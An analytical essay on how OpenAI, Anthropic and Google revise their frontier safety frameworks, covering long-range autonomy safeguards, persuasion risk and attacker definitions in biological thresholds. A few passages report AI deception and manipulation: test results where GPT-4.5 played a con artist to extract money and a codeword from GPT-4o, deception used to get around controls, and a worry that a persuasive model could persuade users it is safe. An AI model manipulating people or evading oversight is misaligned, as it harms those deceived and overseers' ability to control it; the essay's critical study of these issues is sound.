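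OpenAI treats the phrase as a condition for requiring the safeguard. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company says it needs the extra protections only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can operate independently over extended periods. The company says GPT-5.3-Codex did not show such autonomy.

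The framework gives this reading some support. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighboring column, which links this risk to autonomy. A separate table on Research Categories proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any Tracked Category. For cybersecurity, that proposal would add little if the High threshold already triggered the same protections.

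But an appendix to the framework supports the Midas Project's interpretation. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. A model's lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it, and OpenAI would have to present its evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to judge.

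OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. But ten months before the release, Stein-Perlman had written in a footnote to his April 2025 post that the misalignment safeguards might apply only with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The footnote supports OpenAI's claim, but it also shows that a careful reader could spot the ambiguity in time for OpenAI to fix it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

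To catch such cases, a reader also has to check the safety reports, or system cards, that a company publishes with its models between versions of its framework. The useful passages are those in which the company explains what the framework requires, and a quick look can miss them. In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would assume that every safeguard in the row applied.

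A similar question came up in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported disagreement over whether the models that breached Hugging Face had met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI could write its preferred readings into the rewrite of the framework that Axios reported. For example, it might make long-range autonomy an explicit condition for the misalignment safeguards and log the edit as a clarification. But the new wording would exempt GPT-5.3-Codex, which needs those safeguards under the Midas Project's reading of version 2, so a comparison should list the edit as a possible change in substance.

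### What outside trackers catch

Much of the useful tracking comes from individuals who read both versions and publish their notes. Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on OpenAI's log because "It is incomplete." He and Stein-Perlman both noticed that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", the beta's process for finding dangers that were not yet on its list, which the log also fails to mention. Mowshowitz thought this was a serious loss, while Stein-Perlman was glad because he thought the process had never made sense. Their posts are most useful for the old wording they quote, which readers can check whether or not they agree with the author.

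Even someone who tracks changes carefully can miss some. Stein-Perlman caught the dropped fine-tuning tests and the weaker promise on audits, but his post omits the compute trigger and the rule on summarizing evidence.

Google's version 3.1 received a more favorable review in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Its list of what's new covers the same changes as Google's six log entries and includes none of the eight differences in the table above. The post also criticizes Google, for example for never explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. It suggests a reason for merging two risk categories, but the word "presumably" marks this as a guess, not Google's own rationale. The post also says that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind",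 but version 3.0 had already made that switch.

Commercial services report changes faster but in less depth. ConductAtlas, whose site includes the page *Preparedness Framework (Updated April 15, 2025)*, monitors companies' terms and policies and sells same-day alerts when they change. If the service covered the page, an alert could help a reader notice an edit like the one Google made to its September 2025 post. The reader would still have to work out whether the edit changed a threat model or a commitment.

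## Judging a dropped risk category: persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, sixteen months after making it one of the four tracked risks in the beta version. Version 2 doesn't list it even as a Research Category, so the framework no longer commits OpenAI to test for persuasion, develop threat models for it or hold back a model because of it. OpenAI explained the change publicly in one sentence. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the category covered, which criterion it supposedly fails, and what happened to its parts.

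### What the beta tracked

In the beta, OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk that static or interactive content from a model would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as one-to-one canvassing, and OpenAI mainly worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore set most of the levels by comparison with human persuaders.

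| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
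| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

The category also included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative, but it could not release a model that remained High after safeguards.

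### How models scored before the removal

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI rated several models Medium risk for persuasion, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall than the writers' articles, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set before the study, its text was marginally Medium risk and its voice was Low risk.

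The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Talking to GPT-4o shifted their party preferences by 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for talking to another person. A week later, the shifts had shrunk to 0.82% and 1.78%.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a persuasion test that used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human graders rated how persuasive replies from models and forum users seemed, using a five-point scale. The test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A randomly chosen o1 reply outscored a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time, which OpenAI described as short of clearly superhuman performance (above 95%). GPT-4o scored in the same range, and o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o in a separate comparison of political messages.

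OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, lists only two persuasion tests, both of which pitted one AI model against another. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for just $2 or $3, while o1 had received one in 27%. In the other test, GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to say a secret codeword 72% of the time.

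OpenAI added that it was "currently reconsidering our approach". It explained that real-world persuasion also depends on how content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented over time, and that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. This is a reasonable criticism of its own tests. OpenAI had dropped the category by mid-April.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. The published persuasion scores don't show a rise, since GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 were all rated Medium. But the last two tests could show little about how close GPT-4.5 was to High, which is defined by influence over a whole country.

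### The stated reason

OpenAI explained the removal in a box in the body of version 2. After describing its other work on persuasion, OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of the five criteria they fail.

Persuasion most likely failed OpenAI's severity criterion. OpenAI's footnote to "severe harms" defines them as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wrote that the only technical explanation he could find was a different criterion, that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". The decision is hard to challenge because OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, and a critic would need different evidence to answer each explanation.

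The rest of the passage lists things OpenAI does about persuasion, most of them with links.

| What OpenAI cites | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, its rules for model behavior | OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views | Whether the models comply, and how much harm they could do if they didn't |
| Studies of users' emotional well-being and of bias | OpenAI studies some effects on individual users | Whether a model could sway a population |
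| February 2025 report on misuse | OpenAI looks for influence operations and disrupts some | How many it misses |
| Membership of C2PA's steering committee | OpenAI supports standards for recording where media came from | What to do when people know they are talking to an AI and it persuades them anyway |
| Bills in Florida and California | OpenAI supports laws on content provenance | The same problem |

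Like the links in the change log, these citations cover how OpenAI responds to the risk, not how large or reversible the harm could be, so the explanation's grade is "reason only". The link to the Model Spec is also a little confusing, because the box links to the February 2025 version and the change log links to the May 2024 version.

The passage also covers less than the old category did. OpenAI now handles political manipulation and influence operations through usage rules and investigations. Social engineering is now part of Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category that OpenAI created when it split up its old autonomy category. Deception appears in another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, but only as a way for a model to get around its controls. OpenAI does not explain in either the box or the log what happened to scams, which it mentioned at Medium in the beta, or to the extreme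 persuasion it described at Critical.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI based its five criteria for Tracked Categories partly on Meta's framework. A category must meet all five, so persuasion had to fail only one for OpenAI to justify removing it.

| Criterion | OpenAI's test | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Probably, though the path is indirect |
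| Measurable | Evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm | Disputed |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost using older tools, such as those of 2021 | Probably, because of the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following | Disputed |

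OpenAI has a fair argument that election manipulation doesn't meet its severity criterion. A manipulated election could do enormous damage to a country without killing anyone or causing a loss that an economist could estimate. The definition of severe harm doesn't measure that kind of damage, and the beta justified its High threshold for persuasion almost entirely in terms of elections and democracy.

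But the criterion requires only one plausible threat model in the category. A model at the old Critical level could talk officials into handing over weapons secrets, or talk large numbers of people into violence. It is hard to rule out thousands of deaths from either. OpenAI sets Critical thresholds for abilities that models don't yet have, so the fact that no model was known to be that persuasive in 2025 is no reason to leave persuasion out.

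The definition of severe harm had also barely changed. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk in a footnote to the beta as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. Version 2 replaced "many" with "thousands". If persuasion falls short of the new definition, it probably fell short of the old one too, unless OpenAI had learned something in between. OpenAI didn't say that it had made a mistake in 2023 or had new evidence.

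OpenAI counts indirect harm as a reason to track another category, AI self-improvement. Faster research doesn't itself injure anyone, but a rapid acceleration in capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. One could reply that such an acceleration might leave no time for a remedy, whereas persuasion is slower. That reply relies on the fifth criterion, which Mowshowitz thought explained why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

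Mowshowitz partly defended that criterion. He wrote that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he objected that people may not want to undo persuasion once it has worked on them, and that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users that it wasn't dangerous. He thought OpenAI was treating the risk as "mundane and reversible" when it might not stay that way.

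The GPT-4o voice study gives some support to OpenAI's side, since most of the effect disappeared within a week. But a short-lived effect can be enough to change the result of an election held that week. Countries rarely rerun elections, so the result is hard to reverse even if voters' opinions change back.

OpenAI's own publications offer more evidence that persuasion fails on measurability than on any other criterion. The company had admitted in February that its tests missed much of what matters in real-world persuasion. An AI safety researcher also told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the risk is difficult to evaluate before release. However, OpenAI defines Research Categories partly as areas that need more research and threat modeling "before they can be rigorously measured". Failing on measurability would justify demoting persuasion to a Research Category, but not removing it from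 the framework.

### What later experiments can show

Two large studies published after the removal measured persuasion with human participants. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Personalization and model size mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

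Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

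These results weaken the argument that nobody can measure AI persuasion, at least for single conversations. They also weaken the assumption that the effects always fade within days. They suggest that tests of an ordinary model would understate the risk from a model trained to persuade. OpenAI stopped promising to test models trained this way when it dropped its commitment on fine-tuning.

The two studies provide much less evidence about severity. Their participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while a real campaign would first have to get voters to do so. A four-point move on a preference scale is also not the same as 4% of the vote. To estimate deaths or economic losses, one would need to know how many people a campaign could reach, how many of them would act differently, and what would result. The studies' findings are therefore compatible with the view that persuasion fails the severity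 criterion.

### The fuller case for moving nuclear risk

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories in the same revision and gave a better explanation. In the box on category changes, OpenAI wrote that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but that building a working weapon takes fissile material, specialized equipment and a lot of expertise, much of it classified. Legal controls prevent OpenAI from fully studying the problem "outside a classified context".

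This is mainly an argument about measurability, and OpenAI's earlier publications also support it. For the o1 system card, nine specialists had 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They rated 32 of the conversations Low and 10 Medium, after further review of four they had first rated High. OpenAI noted that it had used no classified information, which limited what it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy. It repeated the warning for GPT-4.5.

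The box doesn't link to either report, so its grade is still "reason only". One link would have let readers trace the claim about the limits of testing to a document dated before the change.

OpenAI also said it would keep training its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, test those refusals, consult US national security officials, and prioritize nuclear over radiological research because nuclear harm would probably be greater. As a Research Category, nuclear and radiological risks also get work on threat models and evaluations, periodic reviews for the Safety Advisory Group, and public summaries where feasible. Persuasion gets none of these under the framework, though OpenAI said it would continue to study it.

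Mowshowitz accepted the nuclear change but was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. His different reactions make sense, because OpenAI named the obstacle to tracking nuclear risk and could resume tracking it if it overcame that obstacle. Nobody outside the company knows what finding would lead it to track persuasion again.

### Usage rules or a capability threshold?

The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that the danger of persuasion depends on how people use it. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and time. A company can't observe these in a test before release, but if it monitors its own service, it may be able to spot a campaign and shut it down. OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". No single developer can prevent propaganda, and a threshold at OpenAI wouldn't stop someone from using another company's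 model.

The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He described the risk as more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical or biological attack. Goldman and Kahn also pointed to research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so persuasive ability can do good. But having benefits doesn't set persuasion apart from the categories that OpenAI kept, since the company says that biological and cybersecurity capabilities can help people find cures and protect computer systems.

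Monitoring has limits that matter more as models improve. OpenAI can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, whether it released the weights or someone stole them. Monitoring also detects misuse only after it starts, which is acceptable if society can repair the damage. Usage rules don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model. OpenAI could have kept such a threshold for extreme cases and still handled ordinary political misuse through its rules. Mowshowitz suggested this when he wrote that work on Medium risks belonged elsewhere in the company.

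Some critics objected to the framework's idea of severity. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people with little understanding of AI, and people in authoritarian states. Many of those harms would fall below OpenAI's threshold because they affect people one at a time. Her point is therefore more a reason to question the threshold, or to ask for strong protections outside the framework, than to think OpenAI misapplied its criteria.

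Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was focused on revenue. Experiments can test whether models are becoming more persuasive, but neither the framework nor the system cards can show what motivated the change.

### Google adds the category

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category, Flynn and colleagues at Google announced a Critical Capability Level for "harmful manipulation". It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

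Google made severe harm part of the threshold. A model that was merely good at changing opinions would not reach it, but Google would still have to keep checking for models that could do severe harm. OpenAI could have done something similar by rewriting its High threshold for persuasion in terms of deaths and economic damage.

The post says the addition "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into the mechanisms of manipulation by generative AI. It doesn't give results from that research or explain why the risk had become serious enough to add in 2025. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). In principle, these evaluations address part of the measurability problem, but readers would need the results to know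 how well they track severe harm.

### Why manipulation returned at OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, so it overlaps heavily with the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI didn't present the listing as a change of mind, and the EU Code of Practice is enough to explain it.

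Under the Code (Samwald and colleagues), a risk can get onto a company's list in two ways. Each signatory must work through the risks that its model might pose and decide which are systemic. Under Measure 2.1, it must also identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4". Only the first route leaves room for the company's judgment. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the appendix names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's document has the same four.

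As a signatory, OpenAI could not use its own five criteria to exclude manipulation. Its compliance document sets the threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold. The lower threshold alone might not have brought the category back, because election interference may not cause deaths or losses on that scale.

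Google has also signed the Code, and it introduced its new threshold ten weeks after the final text came out. The Code may have influenced this decision, but Flynn and colleagues did not give it as a reason.

Adding manipulation to the list has changed little about how OpenAI says it will handle the risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but not for this one. It also repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The section on manipulation says that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't set any tiers. Since the Code requires companies to justify their risk tiers, the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may include more detail.

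OpenAI brought back nuclear risk in a similar way. Its compliance document includes nuclear risk under the EU's broader weapons category and repeats the explanation about classified information almost word for word. But the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

The 2026 document gives a clearer reason for its treatment of manipulation than the 2025 framework did. OpenAI says its approach is exploratory because of the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk area. This is a little odd, since OpenAI began tracking the risk in December 2023 and had tested it on thousands of people by August 2024. If the methods are that immature, persuasion fits OpenAI's description of a Research Category, and OpenAI has not explained why it isn't one.

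## Judging a new definition of the attacker in biological and chemical thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all kept biological weapons in their frameworks, but each has changed its definition of the attacker. These changes are easier to miss than a dropped category, because the category keeps its name. They are also harder to judge, because a single change can make a threshold easier for some AI models to reach and harder for others.

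### The four parts of a threshold

A biological or chemical threshold describes an attacker whom a model helps to cause harm. It specifies the attacker's skill and resources (money, time and colleagues), whether the threat is known or novel, and the baseline, meaning what the attacker could have used instead of the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes one attacker with only "basic training", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and another who is an expert. Suppose that in a hypothetical test using a harmless project, access to a model raises biology graduates' success rate from 2% to 10% and specialists' from 60% to 65%. If the threshold measures how much the model adds, the graduates matter more, because they are now five times as likely to succeed. But only the specialists come close to a threshold based on whether attackers can do the job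 reliably with the model. Phrases such as "significantly help" and "enable" could mean either, so switching from novices to experts can make the threshold easier or harder to reach.

Changing the attacker's assumed resources can also make a threshold easier or harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) assumes that the attacker with basic training has funding and up to a year to spend. An attacker with more money and time needs less help from the model, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But a rich attacker could also hire an expert, so the model may add less. Some companies give no figures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes the attacker only as "low-resourced", so evaluators could change what they mean by that without anyone editing the text.

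Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) separated known from novel threats most clearly, with one threshold for non-experts developing known threats and another for experts developing novel ones. Inventing something takes more ability than copying it, so a model will usually reach a threshold for known threats first. Companies often add a minimum level of damage, and a higher minimum makes a threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe".

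A weaker baseline makes any model look more helpful and the threshold easier to reach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a world with the best AI models of 2023, which included GPT-4. A new model would therefore show somewhat less uplift by Anthropic's measure than by the other two.

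### The wordings side by side

The table follows the thresholds through each company's versions. A dash marks a part that the company left open in the threshold itself.

| Threshold | Skill | Resources | Threat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, Medium | "Existing experts" | – | Known | Existing resources, undated |
| OpenAI beta, High | An expert, or anyone with "basic training" | – | Novel for the expert, any for the other | Existing resources, undated |
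| OpenAI beta, Critical | An expert, or "anyone", or no human at all | – | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert, known for "anyone" | Existing resources, undated |
| OpenAI 2, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | – | Known | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI 2, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | – | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert | – |
| Anthropic 2.2, lower | Basic technical background, e.g. an undergraduate science degree | Funding and up to a year | Any | Online resources of 2023 |
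| Anthropic 2.2, upper | Like entry-level PhD biologists | "Moderately resourced state programs" | Novel design is one example | The world of 2023 |
| Anthropic 3.1, lower | Basic technical background | – | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | – |
| Anthropic 3.1, upper | "Expert-backed teams" | Moderate | Damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | – |
| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4, upper | Recent PhDs from top programs | Millions of dollars | Novel, as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
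| Google DeepMind 1.0, amateur | Non-expert | – | Known | "Other means" |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, expert | PhD or above | – | Novel | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | – | Low | A "mass casualty event" | – |
| Google 3.0 and 3.1, critical | – | Low to medium | Severe harm in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI |
| Google 3.1, tracked | – | Low to medium | Significant harm in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI |

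Google has stopped describing the attacker's skill and now describes only resources. An attacker can have one without the other, since a lone PhD may be poor and a rich group may know no biology. OpenAI has done the reverse, describing skill and never mentioning money.

### OpenAI: three attackers who moved

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its description of High from two kinds of attacker to one, and its description of Critical from three routes to two. It moved three of the beta's attackers to a lower level or removed them.

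Giving an expert help with a known threat used to count as Medium and now has no level. OpenAI writes in its log that it removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work. The beta already allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium, so this change had little effect on what it could release.

Before version 2, a model that could help a person with no training with a known threat was at Critical. In version 2, it would count as High, because it would almost certainly help a novice too. The difference is large, because at Critical OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The second log entry indirectly explains the change. In it, OpenAI reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector", and giving more people the ability to make a known weapon arguably doesn't create one.

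The most important change is to how OpenAI classifies a model that helps experts develop novel threats short of the most dangerous kind. In the beta, such a model was High. In version 2, High covers only known threats and Critical covers only novel threats that are "highly dangerous", so the model would meet neither description. OpenAI wanted to catch such models in the beta because a weak novel threat is "a leading indicator" for catastrophic ones, against which defenses such as vaccines may not exist. It gave no reason in version 2 for abandoning this early warning. A focus on severe harm would explain why weak threats don't count by themselves, but not why OpenAI stopped counting them as a sign of worse ones.

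None of these attackers appears in the log's twelve entries, and the box on category changes in the body of the framework doesn't cover biological thresholds. In the introduction, OpenAI attributes its clearer view of the risks to a year of threat modeling, new evaluations and outside consultations, but gives no findings from them. For the two attackers who moved without an entry, the grade is "no reason" in the log, or "reason only" on a generous reading that applies the general definition of Critical to the untrained person.

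OpenAI also left out a change that makes the High threshold stricter. In the beta, it compared models with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, while version 2 fixes the baseline at 2021. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still considers other companies' current models later, when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic: the attacker with basic training

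Anthropic has described its less skilled attacker as "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" in every version from 2.2 to 3.4, but the details around that phrase have changed.

In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic described how it would assess this threshold, in terms close to an experimental design. It would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding, up to one year and no specialized expertise at the start. The threshold tables of versions 3.1 and 3.4 omit the funding, the time limit and the 2023 baseline. Anthropic also added the condition that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a model that helped only with small attacks would no longer count. These changes probably date from the full rewrite in version 3.0, since Anthropic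 lists none of them in the log entry for 3.1.

Version 2.2 also worded the same threshold in two ways. The main table required a model to help people create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, while the appendix required only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped with production but not deployment would have met the threshold under the appendix but perhaps not under the table. Anthropic kept "and" in later versions, which settles the question in favor of the reading that demands less of the company.

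Readers could not have applied either wording exactly. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would call for stronger protection. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but keeping it confidential means that Anthropic could raise or lower the threshold without the public seeing the change.

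### Anthropic: from state programs to expert teams

Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a moderately resourced state program with expert teams as a second attacker. A model would reach the new threshold, CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), if it substantially increased what such a program could do, for instance by designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes" or greatly reducing technical barriers. Anthropic took this to mean that the model would have to raise people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed team.

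In the log, Anthropic explained that the update clarified which thresholds would require protections beyond ASL-3. This gives the threshold's purpose, but not the reason the attacker should be a state program rather than, say, a well-funded private group. The policy lists the kinds of input behind its choice of capabilities, such as commissioned research, expert forecasts and discussions with specialists, but reports no findings from them, so the grade is "reason only". Few critics would object to the direction of the change, since it gave Anthropic one more threat to test for.

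By version 3.1, Anthropic had replaced the state program with "threat actors", giving "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. This is broader because it no longer matters whether a government is involved. A new requirement of damage far beyond COVID-19 makes the threshold much narrower in another respect. Anthropic also dropped the explicit reference to speeding up existing work, although "significantly help" could still cover it. Anthropic had expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, a new and stronger set of protections, while a model that crosses the version 3.1 threshold calls for protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 over a wider range of uses.

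### Version 3.3: clarification or revision?

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold again. It wrote in the log and on its updates page that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The updates page links to a redline, a copy of the policy with the edits marked.

The fullest explanation is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first one Anthropic published under the new wording. The card prints the old and new thresholds side by side and calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold", while the log uses the word "revises".

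| Part | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Stands in for a leading specialist, from design to deployment | Harder to reach |
| Damage | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Team's skill | "Expert-backed" | Support from recent PhDs | Probably harder to reach |
| Team's resources | "Moderately resourced" | "Well-resourced", e.g. millions of dollars | Unclear, as the old term had no figure |
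| Baseline | Not stated | Best AI models of 2023 | Easier to reach as tools improve |

The first row matters most. Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold by being very useful to a team of experts. Under the new one, the model must let the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests in a footnote there may be hundreds of such people.

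Anthropic supports the word "clarification" with an argument about past models. It believes that its earlier arguments for placing a model below the old threshold would also place it below the new one. If so, the new wording doesn't cover any model that the old wording excluded. But a clarification should also keep any model that crossed the old threshold above the new one, and a critic would worry that this wording doesn't. Anthropic's argument doesn't address that case, and its past decisions can't settle it, because it had not found that any model crossed the old threshold.

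Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model, gives some support to its account. According to the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those are the abilities of a leading specialist, so Anthropic may already have been asking whether a model could replace one, and version 3.3 may have changed the text to match its practice. But a model with poor strategic judgment can still "significantly help" a team whose members have good judgment, so Anthropic may also have been applying a more lenient test than its policy described.

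In the same card, Anthropic writes that it is uncertain how much a model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. Version 2.1 named acceleration as one way to cross the threshold. Under version 3.3, a model that made experts faster would not cross it, however large the effect, unless it also removed the need for a specialist.

The new wording also depends on the claim that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. Anthropic cites no evidence for this in the log or the card. Elsewhere in the card, it lists hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and difficulties in acquiring materials among the factors that affect real-world risk and are hard to quantify, and says it is supporting longer studies of some of them. If one of these factors turned out to be the main barrier, a model could remove it and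 still not meet the definition. Anthropic says it chose this team to focus on "realistic" attackers, but it doesn't say how it decided what is realistic.

The log's grade is "reason only". The card deserves a split grade. Its claim about past models is traceable, because readers can check the argument against the system cards for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Its claim about the main barrier, which the new threat model depends on, is "reason only".

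### Google: from skill to resources

Google's first framework covered only biological threats and gave a reason for including each of its two types of attacker. It included non-experts because a lack of knowledge currently keeps many harmful agents out of their reach, and a model could supply that knowledge. It included experts because a very small number of agents could do exceptional harm, and discovering comparable or enhanced ones would raise the chance of a very severe attack or accident. These reasons are arguments, not findings, but readers could learn from them what a model would have to change for the risk to grow.

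In version 2.0, Google replaced both attackers with a single "low-resourced actor" whom the model helps with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The expert with a novel threat was no longer a separate case. Google also widened the category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. In a passage on future work, Google DeepMind said it had updated its thresholds and underlying threat models since version 1.0 and still had much to improve, but it didn't explain the change of attacker. Google's log doesn't explain it either, so the log gets the lowest grade.

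Version 3.0 extended the range to "low to medium resourced actors". This makes the threshold easier to reach, since help for either group is enough. Google comes closest to giving a reason in the column on security, where it writes that these actors are "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". That is a sensible basis for choosing an attacker, and an experiment could check it, but Google cites no experiment. The basis was different in version 1.0, where experts mattered because of the damage they could do, even if a model helped amateurs more.

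Two other terms in version 3.0 are hard for outsiders to apply. "Additional expected harm" combines the probability of an attack with its size, so a small rise in the chance of an enormous attack could count as much as a large rise in the chance of a smaller one. "Reference scenarios" are the specific attacks Google has in mind, which the framework does not list. If they include novel threats, version 3.0 partly restores the expert attacker from version 1.0; otherwise, the gap remains. Google could also change the scenarios without changing the framework's wording, much as Anthropic could change its confidential list.

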